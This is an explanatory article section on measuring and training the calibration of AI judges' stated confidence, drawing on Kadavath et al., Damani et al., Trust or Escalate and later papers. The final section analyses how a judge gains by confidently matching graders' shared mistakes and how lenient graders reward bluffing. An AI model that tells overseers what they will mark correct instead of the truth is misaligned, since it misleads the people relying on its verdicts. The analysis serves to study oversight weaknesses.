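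### Calibrated but uninformative

Suppose three judges name the faulty line of code behind each of 100 crashes, and each judge is right 80 times. The flat judge states 80% confidence every time. The discerning judge states 95% on 80 crashes, where it is right 76 times, and 20% on the other 20, where it is right 4 times. The overconfident judge gives the same answers as the discerning one, but states 99% on those 80 crashes and 90% on the other 20.

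| Judge | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 0.50 | 0.160 |
| Discerning | 0 | 0.875 | 0.070 |
| Overconfident | 0.17 | 0.875 | 0.169 |

*Calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. *Discrimination* (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

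The flat judge is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the engineers choose which crashes to check. If they have time to check 20, they will find about 4 of its 20 errors. With either of the other judges, they would find 16 by checking the crashes where that judge was less confident. The overconfident judge has the worst Brier loss, but the company can correct its confidence by testing it on questions with known answers and learning to read "99%" as 95% and "90%" as 20%. Relabelling can't help with the flat judge, because it gives every answer the same confidence.

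A flat judge can also look calibrated by accident if it is tested only on easy questions. Damani and colleagues trained one model only to answer correctly, and afterwards it stated 85% to 100% confidence on every question. Its calibration error was only 0.09 on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions that it got right about 90% of the time, but 0.88 on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions that it got right 12% of the time. Its discrimination was 0.50 on both sets.

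### Early evidence from language models

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied both abilities in models of up to 52 billion parameters, which are now long out of date. In one experiment, they had a model answer a question, then asked it whether that answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. Without examples in the prompt, this probability was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, the largest models were reasonably well calibrated, and the answers they rated above 50% were right far more often than their answers overall. Showing a model five of its own attempts before it rated one also helped, especially on questions with short answers.

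In another experiment, the model had to predict whether it would know an answer before giving one. The researchers had the model answer each trivia question 30 times, then trained it to predict the share of right answers from the question alone. They then tested it on other kinds of question. The table compares it with a model trained on the first four kinds. Neither model was trained on the maths word problems.

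| Questions | Trivia training only: discrimination | Brier loss | Training on four kinds: discrimination | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The model trained only on trivia could tell easy arithmetic questions from hard ones very well, but its Brier loss was more than four times that of the model with broader training. Its ranking of the questions transferred better than its probabilities did. On story completion, it gave low probabilities to nearly everything, and its loss was 0.431, compared with the 0.25 it would have got by always stating 50%.

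A model that accurately predicts which questions it can answer might have learned only which questions are hard for everyone. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two similar models trained on different texts, and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. Predictions also changed when the prompt contained relevant information. One model's predicted chance of naming the state whose rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013 rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included an article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

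### Training with the combined score

Damani and colleagues used the combined score to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is now outdated. They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require a reader to combine facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions included both necessary paragraphs, a third only one and a third neither, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The model wrote its reasoning and its answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, and finally a number for its confidence. The researchers tested it on HotpotQA and on six unfamiliar sets of questions, including trivia, science and maths.

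| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Discrimination | Calibration error | Unfamiliar sets: accuracy | Discrimination | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model predicting its errors | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Half a point for declining | 62.1% | 0.61 | 0.31 | 54% | 0.59 | 0.35 |
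| Correctness minus Brier loss | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The combined score lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point and almost eliminated the calibration error there. Training on correctness alone made calibration on unfamiliar questions worse than it was before training. The model that earned half a point for declining was in effect trained to answer whenever it had more than a 50% chance of being right, so the training gave it little incentive to distinguish a 60% chance from a 90% chance.

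On the unfamiliar sets, the combined score was still the best of these methods, but its average calibration error was large, at 0.21. The error was 0.06 on trivia but 0.34 on SimpleQA, where the model was right 12% of the time. The combined score's Brier loss on SimpleQA was 0.24, while giving every answer a 12% chance of being right would have produced a loss of about 0.11.

Damani and colleagues also checked whether the model's confidence in different answers to the same question added up to 100%. On HotpotQA questions, the total was usually about 100%. On unfamiliar questions it was often higher, although closer to 100% than after training on correctness alone. Training with a score based on known answers had made the model more consistent, mainly on the kind of question it had trained on, even though the score did not penalise contradictions.

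Later attempts to use the combined score have had mixed results. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a similar experiment with a newer model, Qwen3-14B, on trivia questions. In the longest run (437 training steps), the model's average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93%, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had made little effort to find good settings, so this shows only that training with the combined score doesn't automatically work. They then trained the model directly on examples of suitable confidence statements, and its calibration error on the familiar questions fell to 0.031.

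*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points to a likely reason for such failures. The training algorithm compares a model's responses to the same question, so it can learn only from confidence levels the model already states. If every response states 92%, the rewards differ only by whether the answer is right, and they give no signal to raise or lower the confidence.

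The most recent comparison suggests that other rewards of this type have the same problem. In *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models trained on maths with the combined score, or with three related rewards, were overconfident overall. The model trained with the combined score almost never stated very low confidence. Its calibration error was smaller than that of the paper's own method, CARE, on the kind of questions it had trained on, but not on unfamiliar ones. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps correctness minus Brier loss as part of its reward, and has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

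So a judge's good calibration on a company's usual patches is only weak evidence that it will be well calibrated on a new kind. The company should repeat the test on patches of the new kind whose answers are known. Until then, it would be safer to use the judge's confidence only to decide which patches to check first.

### Passing hard cases on

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses a judge's confidence to decide which judge should answer. A cheap language model first compares two texts, such as two chatbot replies. If its confidence reaches a threshold, its verdict stands. Otherwise the comparison goes to a stronger model, which has its own threshold. If even the strongest model's confidence falls below its threshold, the system gives no verdict and leaves the comparison to people.

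They found that asking a model judge to state its confidence worked poorly. On one set of chatbot replies, GPT-4's stated confidence had a discrimination of only 0.55. They got better results with *simulated annotators*. They showed the model a few comparisons along with one human annotator's preferences, asked it for a verdict, and repeated this with examples from up to five annotators. They took the average probability the model gave its verdict as its confidence. This raised GPT-4's discrimination to 0.72 and cut its calibration error from 0.22 to 0.10.

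To set a threshold $\lambda$, they use a sample of comparisons that people have already judged. They start with a very high threshold and count how often the model disagrees with people on the examples above it. From this count they calculate an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement, allowing for luck. They then lower the threshold step by step, and stop before the limit exceeds the chosen maximum $\alpha$. The resulting guarantee is

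$$\Pr(\text{model agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha,$$

and it holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the chance of having drawn a misleading sample. With $\delta = 10\%$, a model that agrees with people on all of 45 examples above the threshold supports a limit of 5%. A limit of 1% would take 230 examples without a single disagreement.

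Jung and colleagues tested a chain of three models, all now outdated, on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot replies. They used 500 labelled comparisons, set the target at 85% agreement with people and repeated the test with 1,000 random splits of the data. The chain gave a verdict on 63% of the comparisons and met the target in 91% of the tests, as the theory predicts for $\delta = 10\%$. GPT-4 gave fewer than a fifth of those verdicts. When it judged every comparison alone, it agreed with people only about 78% of the time. Accepting GPT-4's verdicts whenever its confidence was at least 85% met the target in 0.1% of the tests.

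The guarantee assumes that new questions come from the same source as the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tried breaking this assumption by setting the thresholds with replies from one group of chatbots and testing on replies from another. The chain still met its targets more than 90% of the time, though it gave slightly fewer verdicts. This is encouraging, but the conversations and voters were of the same kind, so the change was smaller than moving from web pages to cryptography.

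The guarantee is also an average over all the accepted verdicts. Suppose a company sets its thresholds by auditing patches, and 5% of the accepted verdicts are on patches that involve cryptography. A judge that is right on half of these and 97% of the rest would still be right on about 95% overall. If cryptographic flaws cost the company the most, it needs a separate threshold for cryptographic patches, set from their own sample of audits.

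### Errors shared with the examiner

All these methods compare the judge's answers with somebody else's verdicts. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that they asked the model whether an answer is true "according to humans". When the verdicts are wrong, a judge's confidence measures how well it predicts them.

Occasional leniency by the examiner does limited damage. Kalai and colleagues note that some benchmarks use language models as graders, which may accept a bluff. If a grader passes a fraction $b$ of wrong answers at random, answering pays whenever the judge's confidence exceeds

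$$\frac{t-b}{1-b}.$$

If the threshold is 75% and the grader passes 20% of wrong answers, the effective threshold drops to about 69%. The company can correct for this by raising the penalty, if it can estimate $b$.

Errors that the judge and the engineers share are much harder to correct, as with audits. If they all wrongly trust the same library, the judge says with 95% confidence that each patch relying on it is safe, and the engineers mark those answers as correct. The judge's calibration error is therefore small and its combined score is high. It never declines to judge such a patch, so nobody checks the patch again.

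A judge that knows the engineers' answer is wrong would lose points for saying so. If it expects the engineers to mark "safe" as correct 95% of the time, it can expect an average score of 0.90 for answering "safe" with 95% confidence and −0.88 for answering "unsafe" with 99% confidence.

Passing hard cases to people doesn't solve this, because the cases in question don't look hard. In a follow-up to the Chatbot Arena test, Jung and colleagues collected several human opinions on each comparison. On average, 90% of people sided with the majority on the comparisons the chain had judged, and 82% on those it had declined. The chain was declining comparisons on which people disagreed more, as simulated annotators are designed to do, since they estimate how far people would agree. Where people agree and are wrong, the method will tend to be confident, and its verdict will match theirs.
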